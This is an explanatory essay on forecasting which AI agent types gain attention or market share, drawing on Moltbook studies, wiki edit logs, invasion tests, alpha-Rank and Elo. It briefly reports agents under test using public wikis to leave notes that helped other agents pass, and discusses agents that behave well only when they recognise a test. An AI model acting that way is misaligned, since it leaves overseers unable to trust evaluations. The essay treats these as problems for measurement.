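The ranking of agents depends heavily on what one counts. According to figures in Li, Li and Zhou (2026), *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, the ten most prolific commenters had written about 42% of all comments by 8 February, while the ten agents who received the most comments had received only about 2%. A few agents wrote to almost everyone, and comments were spread widely among the agents who posted.

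Upvotes were far more concentrated than comments. Price and colleagues found that 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes. Leaving out the top 16 accounts lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.992 to 0.837, so much of the concentration came from a handful of accounts. One post had 886,840 upvotes, about 59 times the number of accounts they saw posting or commenting. Moltbook did not stop people from registering accounts in bulk, so a large number of votes may not mean that many independent agents liked a post.

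### Popularity without offspring

An agent that receives many upvotes is not automatically copied, but popularity could still change the population if owners copied popular agents or if agents learned to imitate popular writing.

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents learn from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten posts were more like the three with the highest scores or the three with the lowest. On average, the agents moved no closer to their successful posts, and shuffling the scores at random gave almost the same results. Agents who commented on a post did not start to write more like it either.

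*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites partly conflicting work, in which agents did shift towards content that attracted upvotes. The test by Li, Li and Zhou compares the average wording and meaning of whole groups of posts, so it could miss a narrow change, such as a catchier kind of opening.

If agents mostly ignore votes, the replicator equation does not describe how types spread on Moltbook, even if the votes are very unequal. A popular personality would spread only if people noticed it and set up more agents like it. The records of posts and votes do not show how often that happened.

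### Whether the same agents stay on top

Li, Li and Zhou found that the most influential accounts changed from day to day. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found a densely connected core of 140 agents and described it as stable. The two studies cover nearly the same days but measured different things.

| | Li, Li and Zhou | Li, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
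| Period | launch to 8 February | launch to 4 February |
| Network | one for each day, and a cumulative one | a single cumulative one |
| Measure | PageRank | *k*-core |
| Result | fewer than ten leading agents at a time, with changing membership | 140 agents with at least 49 links each inside the core |

PageRank gives an agent a high score if many agents comment on it, especially agents that have high scores themselves. Li, Li and Zhou ranked each day's scores, found the largest gap between adjacent scores, and counted every agent above the gap as a leader.

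This method can exaggerate change. Suppose the top four scores are 10, 9, 5 and 4.9 on Monday. The largest gap comes after the second agent, so there are two leaders. On Tuesday the same agents score 10, 7, 6 and 5.9. Now the largest gap comes after the first agent, so the second no longer counts as a leader, although it is still in second place.

To find the core, Li, Ma and colleagues repeatedly removed agents with few links until each remaining agent had at least 49 links to the others. Links count in both directions, so an agent can enter the core by commenting on many others, even if few of them answer. Two of the core members that Li, Ma and colleagues name, FinallyOffline and Editor-in-Chief, were also among the ten most prolific commenters in the other study. A single snapshot cannot show that the core was stable, and because a cumulative network never loses a link, an agent that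 commented a lot on 31 January and then stopped could still belong to the core on 4 February.

The two results are compatible, since attention moved between agents in the daily networks while some agents built up many links in the cumulative one.

An agent called eudaemon_0 had received more comments than any other by 8 February, and it also ranked first by PageRank in the cumulative networks of both Li, Ma and colleagues and Price and colleagues. The three datasets overlap, so these results are not independent. Eudaemon_0 was also far from dominating the platform, having received only about 0.2% of all comments.

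None of this shows which agents were leading months later. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed Moltbook until 6 October. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90%. By the end, only a few tens of new agents became active each day. Of the 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented, fewer than 7% can have been active in a typical late week. An agent that led in February therefore had to win over a much smaller audience to lead in October.

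### Being active and being noticed

An agent's activity only weakly predicts the attention it receives, so looking for the busiest agents would be a simple but unreliable way to pick future leaders. Li, Ma and colleagues compared the number of agents that each agent had commented on with the number that had commented on it. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.211, and the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 0.422. A straight-line forecast based on activity would so explain only about 4% of the variation in attention. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a similarly weak correlation of 0.25 between an agent's number of posts and its number of followers.

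Some agents attracted attention even though they contacted very few others. In the study by Li, Ma and colleagues, two of the ten agents with the highest PageRank had commented on just two others. Price and colleagues found no overlap between the 20 agents who did most to direct attention to popular posts and the 20 who received most of that attention.

Activity predicted another kind of influence much better. *Betweenness* measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others in the network, and so how well placed it is to pass information between groups. Its Pearson correlation with the number of agents commented on was 0.875. This is partly true by construction, because an agent that comments everywhere creates short routes through itself. Betweenness was also more concentrated than engagement. In *MoltGraph*, the top 1% of agents had 29% of the engagement but between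 46% and 65% of the betweenness, depending on how one draws the network.

All these correlations are between activity and attention over the same period. A forecast would have to use activity in one week to predict attention in a later one, and that correlation could be even weaker.

### The advantage of arriving early

Price and colleagues divided the agents that had posted into four equal groups by the date of their first post. Agents in the earliest quarter received an average of 1,692 upvotes, and those in the following quarters averaged 33, 16 and 1.9. A few very popular accounts raise the first average, but the median was also higher in the earliest quarter (21 upvotes) than in the latest (1).

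Early agents had more time to collect votes, which exaggerates the gap. Time may not explain the whole gap, because most posts on Moltbook stop receiving comments within hours. Early agents also had much less competition for readers. Price and colleagues recorded four posts on 28 January, the first day, and 7,899 on 2 February.

The early agents may also have been better, since the people who set them up may have been more skilled than those who followed. Or the platform may have promoted the first accounts. As with the urn models of early luck, the record alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Arrival date is easy to measure and was correlated with popularity here, but a developer who launches an ordinary agent early on another platform may not get the same result.

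### Owners, default settings and spam

Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind them, or 88 agents per person. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia note that only about 12% of the registered agents ever posted or commented.

Inequality between agents can be very different from inequality between the people who own them. Suppose 100 agents all receive the same attention, so that their Gini coefficient is zero. If one person owns 91 of them and nine other people own one each, that person has 91% of the attention. Anyone who can afford to run more agents can gain a larger share of a platform's attention, even if every agent is average. Predicting who will gain influence requires knowing who owns which agents, and the public records do not include this.

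People could also post through their agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an API key, a code that programs use to log in, could post on behalf of any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the platform. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia think it implausible that people directed most interactions, because there were more than 19 million comments. But a small number of posts received most of the votes, so people could have affected the rankings without writing many posts.

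Hou and Ji add that people also wrote the agents' instructions and designed the platform, so the network may reflect those choices rather than anything typical of AI agents. For example, every new agent joins five communities by default, and one of them, "general", received 68% of the posts in Holtz's data. That share is weak evidence of what agents prefer. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia exclude these five communities when they compare community sizes, but the remaining ones are still very unequal.

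Spam distorts the totals as well. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that spam accounts had flooded 33,578 posts, which were under 1% of all posts but contained about half of the comments in the dataset. In Holtz's data, 34% of messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates made up 16% of all messages. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the typical agent made four contributions, while the two most active made more than 900,000 each. A high Gini coefficient for activity may mainly show that a few owners let their programs run without limits.

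### Copying what is in view

Edit logs from a few small public wikis give a clearer view of why agents gather around the same things. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit these wikis and used them to leave notes that helped other agents with the test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames. The logs show which pages and recent edits each agent could have seen before it wrote.

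The wiki had no index, so agents found pages mainly through a list of recent edits. A page with 20 of the last 100 entries had about a one-in-five chance of being chosen next. Among pages that had attracted a similar number of agents, those with ten entries in the list were about eight times as likely to attract the next agent as those with one. Past popularity mattered much less among pages with similar numbers of recent entries. A page with a few authors was about 2.3 times as attractive as a new one, but a page with 50 authors had no further advantage.

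A very simple model reproduces how unevenly agents were spread across pages. Each time an agent needs a page, it creates one with 26% probability and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and uses that page. In the model, 2.8% of pages attract at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the actual wiki. The model does not include the quality or usefulness of a page. Pages become popular because every edit puts them back at the top of the list of recent edits, where the next agent is likely to see them.

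A forecaster could learn this rule from individual choices and then predict how concentrated attention would become, but not which pages would get the most of it. The rule also makes the agents easy to steer. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia warn that anyone who writes on the page first, or while few others are writing, can influence all the agents that arrive later.

Copying may add less to concentration than this suggests, because agents running similar models may choose the same things independently. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which communities of 100 agents chose from 114 scientific papers. Agents in some communities could see what others had chosen. The Gini coefficient of the papers' popularity averaged 0.75 without this information and 0.84 with it. With the information, the number of papers chosen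 by at least one agent fell from about 75 to 53. Copying may not explain all of that fall, because agents with social information also chose fewer papers each, about 14 instead of 17.

### When habits outweigh early accidents

The agents on the wiki also copied each other's wording, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of the test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia found that the chance of writing one of two competing forms, A and B, was close to

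habit A + (1 − habit A − habit B) × share of A on the page.

Habit A is the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and habit B is the chance that it writes B when it sees only A. Both are local facts, because a tester can measure them by showing single agents a page that contains only A or only B.

On average, the share of A stops changing when it equals the chance of writing A. Solving for that share gives

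long-run share of A = habit A ÷ (habit A + habit B).

If agents write A 14% of the time when they see only B, and B 7% of the time when they see only A, then A should average two thirds of what they write in the long run, whichever form came first.

How soon this happens depends on the sum of the two habits. That sum averaged 0.28 for matters of style, such as capital letters, and 0.09 for terms agents had invented on the wiki. Suppose the first ten uses on a page all happen to take the same form, and each later agent responds to everything written there so far. After 1,000 uses, about 28% of the initial deviation from the long-run share would remain for a matter of style, and about 66% for an invented term.

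The median page on the wiki received edits for only about an hour. Most pages therefore stopped growing long before the agents' habits could outweigh what the first few agents had written, and different pages settled on different wordings. The agents' habits would help predict which style becomes common across the whole wiki, but a page's first few lines would be a better guide to its wording.

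## From a cheap measurement to a forecast

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia could forecast the long-run balance between two wordings from the two habits they measured on the wiki, but only because they had first worked out how agents chose what to write. Someone monitoring deployed agents should likewise start by finding out what is changing the shares.

### What is changing the shares

Suppose one agent type's share of spending on a platform rises from 10% to 14% in three months. A forecaster can use account records to split this rise into three parts: users who switched from other types, accounts that grew because their agents earned more, and customers whose supplier replaced one model with another. The forecaster can then decide what to measure based on which part is largest.

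If most of the rise comes from users switching agents, the forecaster needs to know what users notice about each other's agents and how many stay with each type. If it comes from reinvested earnings, the agents' returns and savings matter more. If a developer made the change, shares will jump on release dates, and payoffs among the existing agents may help little with the forecast. The forecaster then needs the developer's test results and reasons for choosing a model, and has to consider models nobody uses yet.

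Switching can lead to different outcomes depending on why users switch. Suppose that assistants A and B each have half of the users, and that in one month 5% of A's users move to B and 10% of B's users move to A. If these rates stay fixed, A's share settles where the two flows balance, at 10 ÷ (5 + 10), or two thirds. But if people switch because they meet satisfied users of the other assistant, B loses users faster as A spreads, and A ends up with nearly everyone. The first month's data fit both explanations, but the switching rates would differ by the time A has 60% of users. With fixed rates, A still loses 5% of its users a month and B loses 10%, while with copying A loses 4% and B loses 12%.

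### Seven measurements

| Measurement | How to take it | What it forecasts | Assumption | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth advantage | Compare the ratio of two types' shares on several dates | Which type gains, and how soon | The advantage stays constant | Small samples, or an advantage that shrinks as the type spreads |
| Log score of forecasts | Average the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened | Who gains wealth in a betting market | Agents bet according to their forecasts, and gains compound | All-in bets, or questions nobody can bet on |
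| Fraction of earnings reinvested | Subtract fees, computing costs and withdrawals in the account records | Which of two equally accurate agents gains wealth | The fraction stays the same as the agent grows richer | Deposits from the owner that look like earnings |
| Conditional cooperation | Count how often the agent cooperates after each outcome of the previous round | Whether the type can sustain cooperation and resist exploitation | Tests match real games in length, group size and noise | Averaging over situations that rarely occur |
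| Payoff when rare and when common | Run the two-way invasion test described below | Takeover, coexistence or a tipping point | Two types, whose order changes at most once as shares change | A third type, or trials that are too short |
| Response speed | Time each agent's offers against its rivals' under the same load | Who wins customers | Buyers accept early offers | Buyers who compare offers, or speed that causes errors |
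| User retention | Follow users of each type and count how many stay or switch | The share a type can hold | Switching rates stay constant | Contracts that prevent switching, or unusually loyal early users |

Some of these measurements are useful only in combination. An agent that keeps 99% of its wealth each round gains about 0.02 nats on one that keeps 97%, so the second agent needs a log score at least that much higher to keep up. User retention also has to be combined with the rate at which a type attracts new users, because a type that keeps all its users still cannot grow without attracting new ones.

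A tester can calculate an agent's claimed information before any outcomes are known, but this figure is too high if the agent is overconfident. The log score is safer because it uses the actual outcomes.

Willis and colleagues recommend two inexpensive checks before releasing agents that play social dilemmas: fingerprinting each model and testing it with agents of the same model. Their results for large groups suggest using both, because the average cooperation rate alone did not identify the winner.

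### The two-way invasion test

You can run the pair of trials suggested earlier for old and updated agents on any two types, A and B. In the first trial, you put a few A among many B, wait until B's results are steady, and see which type does better. In the second, you swap the two types.

| A when rare | B when rare | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| gains | loses | A takes over |
| loses | gains | B takes over |
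| gains | gains | A and B coexist |
| loses | loses | there is a tipping point, so the starting shares decide |

Suppose in one trial, 5 A agents among 95 B agents each earn 2 points more than the B agents, and in another, 95 A agents among 5 B agents each earn 1 point less. Each type does better when it is rare, so the forecast is coexistence. If agents meet in pairs, A's lead falls linearly as its share of the population grows, reaching zero at about 65%. A third trial at that mix would check the forecast. If one type clearly does better there, the lead is not linear, perhaps because agents interact in larger groups.

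A newcomer's chance of becoming established depends on both its average growth when rare and how much that growth varies. Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb (2022) explain in *Quantifying invasibility* that the average can therefore rise while the chance falls. In a simple random-walk model, a newcomer that starts with ten users and dies out if it falls below one is almost certain to survive if its log growth averages 0.02 per week with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average is 0.03 but the standard deviation is 0.4, its chance of survival is only 58%. The tester should therefore repeat the trial and record the spread of the results.

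### Invasion tests with more than two types

*A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* warns that when there are many types, they may not all coexist even if each can grow when rare. In *Permanence via invasion graphs*, Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022) worked out when knowing which types can invade is enough to tell whether all of them coexist. Their method starts with a diagram that has a point for each set of types that can live together. An arrow leads from one set to another if the types gained can grow in the first set and the types lost cannot grow back in the second. If the arrows never form a loop and some technical conditions hold, all the types coexist as long as every smaller set in the diagram can be invaded by at least one missing type.

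A forecast can require very few tests. In the earlier example of three competing species, B drives out C when A is absent, but A suppresses B enough for C to survive. We only need to test whether C can grow among A and B, B among A and C, and A among B alone. All three tests succeed, so the species coexist.

When types beat each other in a loop, the forecaster has to measure both whether each type can invade and how fast it does.

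Several newcomers may also arrive at once. *Estimates of microbial community stability using relative invader growth rates are robust* describes an experiment with five species of bacteria, in which tests with one invader at a time usually predicted whether a species could invade alongside others. The main exception was *Stenotrophomonas*, which failed only once when it invaded alone but accounted for 10 of the 14 failures when other species invaded too. If several companies are about to release agents, testing them together would be worthwhile.

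### Building a payoff table from simulations

Testing an aggressive agent on real users could harm them. The alternative is to simulate the market and estimate payoffs from the simulation, an approach called *empirical game-theoretic analysis*. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, review more than twenty years of this work. A forecaster could apply it in four steps:

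1. Choose the types and build a simulator in which they can interact.
2. Run each combination of types many times and average the payoffs.
3. Use the resulting table to predict a stable population, for example by running the replicator equation from many starting mixes.
4. Test types that were left out. If one of them would do better than the agents in the predicted population, add it to the table and repeat.

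Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders who compete in a series of auctions. Each bidder always bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its collection. After 10,000 simulations of each combination of strategies, the only stable outcome was for everyone to bid 30%, which earned each bidder 51.5. A fourth strategy, bidding 40%, would earn 50.5 against two bidders who bid 30%, so adding it does not change the forecast.

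The fourth step matters because a table can only predict the success of types it includes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's forecasts for Kimi K2 agents stopped at the third step, so some other instruction might have displaced the predicted winners.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. Six types can form 126 groups of four, but about 11 million groups of 64. Wellman and colleagues describe a shortcut in which a single agent faces a few blocks of identical agents. Dividing the other 63 agents into three blocks of 21 leaves only 336 combinations to simulate. The shortcut can be badly wrong in the worst case, but it has been reasonably accurate for many games, including simulated financial markets with up to 216 traders.

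### Following which type replaces which

The replicator equation describes a large population with all the types present. If new types appear only rarely, the population may instead consist almost entirely of one type until another replaces it. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to rank agents.

Their method takes a table of payoffs and imagines a population of *m* agents that all belong to one type. One agent then tries another type, chosen at random. The newcomer's type either takes over or vanishes before anyone tries another, and its fixation probability is

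(1 − e^(−α × gap)) ÷ (1 − e^(−m × α × gap)),

where the gap is the newcomer's payoff minus the resident's, and α is the selection strength. If the gap is zero, the probability is 1/m.

These probabilities define a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each state is a population of a single type. A type's score is the long-run fraction of time the chain spends in that type's state.

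Suppose that A beats B in 90% of matches, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. A pair's gap is the difference between its two agents' win rates, so the gap is 0.8 for A against B and 0.2 for the other two pairs. The results below are for 50 agents and α = 1.

| Current population | Type that can replace it | Chance that one such newcomer takes over | Average number of newcomers before replacement | Fraction of time |
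|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | C | 18% | 11 | 43% |
| All B | A | 55% | 3.6 | 14% |
| All C | B | 18% | 11 | 43% |

The average wait takes into account that half of all newcomers are of the type with almost no chance. The population cycles from A to C to B and back to A, and it leaves B soonest because B loses heavily to A.

These scores are shares of time. At almost any moment one type has the whole population, so A's score of 43% means there is a 43% chance that A will hold the whole population at a distant date, not that A will have 43% of the users.

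### What a single rating hides

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player one number and predicts a match from the difference between two players' numbers. In this example, when fitted to equal numbers of matches between each pair, it puts A 72 points above C and C 72 points above B, so it predicts that A will beat C in 60% of matches and C will beat B in 60%. In fact, C beats A in 60% of matches and B beats C in 60%. Elo ranks A above C because A has a higher average win rate, which hides A's weakness against C.

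The replicator equation gives another ranking. In a large population where all three types are present, their shares keep cycling, but C averages two thirds of the users, while A and B average one sixth each. C does well because A keeps B's share low, and B is the only type that beats C. So A leads by Elo rating, A and C tie when newcomers are rare, and C leads on average when all three compete at once.

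Real agents can form such cycles too. Omidshafiei and colleagues found many among ten programs that played simulated football. They also ranked 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different stages of training. The final version ranked first, but one saved 86% of the way through training ranked above three later versions.

### Adapting α-Rank for forecasting

Omidshafiei and colleagues designed α-Rank to rank agents, so they increase α until the ranking stops changing. In the example above, this would make every possible replacement succeed, and each type would dominate the population a third of the time. A forecaster should instead choose an α that matches how strongly payoffs affect real users' choices, which one can estimate from records of who switched.

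The other problem is that, for a single population, α-Rank compares only what two types earn against each other. This doesn't matter when payoffs are win rates, because every type wins half of its matches against itself. But in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, α-Rank would put Always Defect first because it outscores Tit for Tat, and would leave out what Tit for Tat agents earn from each other. A forecaster can correct this by recalculating the payoff gap for each possible number of newcomers, as in the longer formula for fixation probability.

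*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) extends α-Rank to games in which the situation changes as the agents act. Such games are closer than a single match to the work most deployed agents do.

### From 1% to 2% in ten weeks

We can forecast when a type will become common from its early growth. Suppose a new assistant's share of users rises from 1% to 2% in ten weeks. Its odds, meaning its share divided by everyone else's, rise from 1/99 to 2/98. The logarithm of the odds rises from −4.595 to −3.892, or by about 0.070 a week.

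The assistant reaches half of all users when its odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero. At the same rate, this takes another

3.892 ÷ 0.070 ≈ 55 weeks.

If the true rate is 30% higher, it takes about 43 weeks, and if it is 30% lower, about 79.

Reducing the error in the growth rate to 30% takes surveys of thousands of users. If the two shares come from separate surveys of 1,000 users, the assistant has about 10 users in the first and 20 in the second. The standard error of the growth rate is then about 55% of the rate, so the assistant might not be growing at all. The standard error falls to 30% with about 3,400 users in each survey, and a 95% range of plus or minus 30% requires about 13,000 in each.

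Later surveys can show whether the advantage is constant. In this example, the forecast share 20 weeks after the second survey is 7.7%. If the actual share is 5%, the weekly rate since the second survey has been about 0.047 instead of 0.070. At this rate, the assistant would need another 62 weeks to reach half, instead of the 35 that remained under the original forecast. If the rate keeps falling, the assistant may never reach half.

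Comparing the assistant with all its rivals combined can also mislead. If weaker rivals lose users to a strong one, the average rival improves and the assistant's advantage shrinks, even if the assistant has not changed. Calculating its growth against each major rival separately is therefore better.

### Noisy payoffs

Payoff tables also contain sampling errors, and a small error can reverse the predicted direction between two similar types. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many games are enough to get every such direction right under strong selection. For each combination of types, the number is

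8 × (largest payoff ÷ smallest gap)² × ln(2 × combinations × players ÷ allowed chance of error).

In the example with A, B and C, suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The smallest gap is 0.2, and there are nine combinations, counting who plays in which position. For a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 1,300 games per combination. Halving the smallest gap would roughly quadruple the number of games.

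This is a cautious guarantee, and fewer games may be enough in practice. Rowland and colleagues also describe ways to save effort by playing more games between types whose order is still uncertain. Correcting for luck can save effort too. Wellman and colleagues report that, in a simulated supply chain where each run took seven hours of computing, adjusting the results for customer demand reduced the number of runs needed by up to half.

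After the games, the forecaster can estimate the remaining uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing a new set of results at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recalculating the payoff table and the forecast. If A dominates in 600 of 1,000 recalculations, the forecaster should not be nearly certain that A will win, even if the original table clearly favoured A.

### Agents that behave differently under test

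An agent may change its behaviour because the test differs from its normal work, as Gemini did when matches became very short. An agent that can recognise a test could also behave well only while someone is checking.

The best protection is to measure agents on a random sample of real transactions. Where this isn't possible, testers can build tests from records of real jobs and later compare the results with what the agent does after release. If an agent cooperates in 95% of tests but only 80% of similar real cases, the forecast should use 80%.

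Reading the agent's program in advance, as in the experiments by Willis and colleagues, would avoid this problem, but most deployed agents decide what to do while they are running.

### Updates and adaptation

In the example, the growing assistant was forecast to reach half of all users in 55 weeks. If its developer updates it every 13 weeks, it will change four times before then, and its rivals will probably change too. The measured advantage applies only to the current versions, so a forecaster should treat each update as a new type, repeat a short set of tests after it, and put less confidence in any forecast that extends past the next update.

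Agents can also change their behaviour without an update. In the experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, about 90% of the agents' responses after the first round showed some sign of reacting to the opponent's previous program. Payoffs measured in one round can therefore be out of date by the next, so a test of adaptive agents has to last long enough for them to respond to each other.

### Types that do not exist yet

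A forecaster cannot identify a future competitor by measuring current agents, but can use past records to roughly estimate the chance that a new type will take the lead. Suppose that in two of the last five years, the type leading at the end of the year had not existed at the start. The forecaster might then give a 40% chance to "a type not yet released" and divide the other 60% among the existing types. Five years are too few for a precise estimate, but leaving out this possibility would mean giving it no chance.

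### Agents tuned to the measurement

Once developers know which measurement matters, they may raise the score without improving the outcome it was supposed to predict. A sales agent could appear fast by instantly sending an empty offer, or a company could raise retention by using long contracts. Some of the programs that Axelrod bred against fixed opponents raised their scores in a similar way.

The log score is harder to manipulate. If the tester chooses the questions and nobody knows the answers yet, an agent gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities it believes. But this protection disappears if the agent can choose which questions to answer or can influence the outcomes.

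For other measurements, testers can keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly. They should also check whether agents with higher scores still later gain larger shares. If that relationship weakens after a measurement becomes public, developers may be tuning their agents to the measurement.

### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast of dominance should state which type will dominate, by what date and with what probability, and what share counts as dominance. The forecaster should record the forecast and choose which markets to include before the outcome is known, because choosing the markets later would bring in too many types that people noticed only because they had succeeded.

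The simplest rival forecast is that today's leader will stay ahead. We can estimate the probability of this from how often leaders stayed ahead in earlier markets. Suppose they did so 80% of the time, and that in ten new markets, eight leaders stay ahead. This forecast gives each of the ten leaders an 80% chance of staying ahead.

Suppose that a forecaster gives the current leader a 95% chance of staying ahead in six of the markets where it does so, 70% in the other two, and 60% in the two where it loses. The forecaster and the simple rule both favour the leader in all ten markets, so both are right eight times. But the average log score is −0.29 for the forecaster and −0.50 for the simple rule. The forecaster scores better because it is less confident in the markets where the leader loses, which a count of correct predictions would not show.

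Forecasts of exact shares need a different baseline, the assumption that shares won't change. For virus variants in the United States, a fitted growth curve had about half the error of that assumption at 30 days. Forecasters of AI agents could make the same comparison at one, three and twelve months to find out how far ahead their measurements are useful.

They should also check that their stated ranges contain the later result as often as intended, since the ranges forecast for virus variants were too narrow. Ten markets provide much less evidence than they seem to if the same few models compete in all of them, because one unexpected release could change the leader in several at once.
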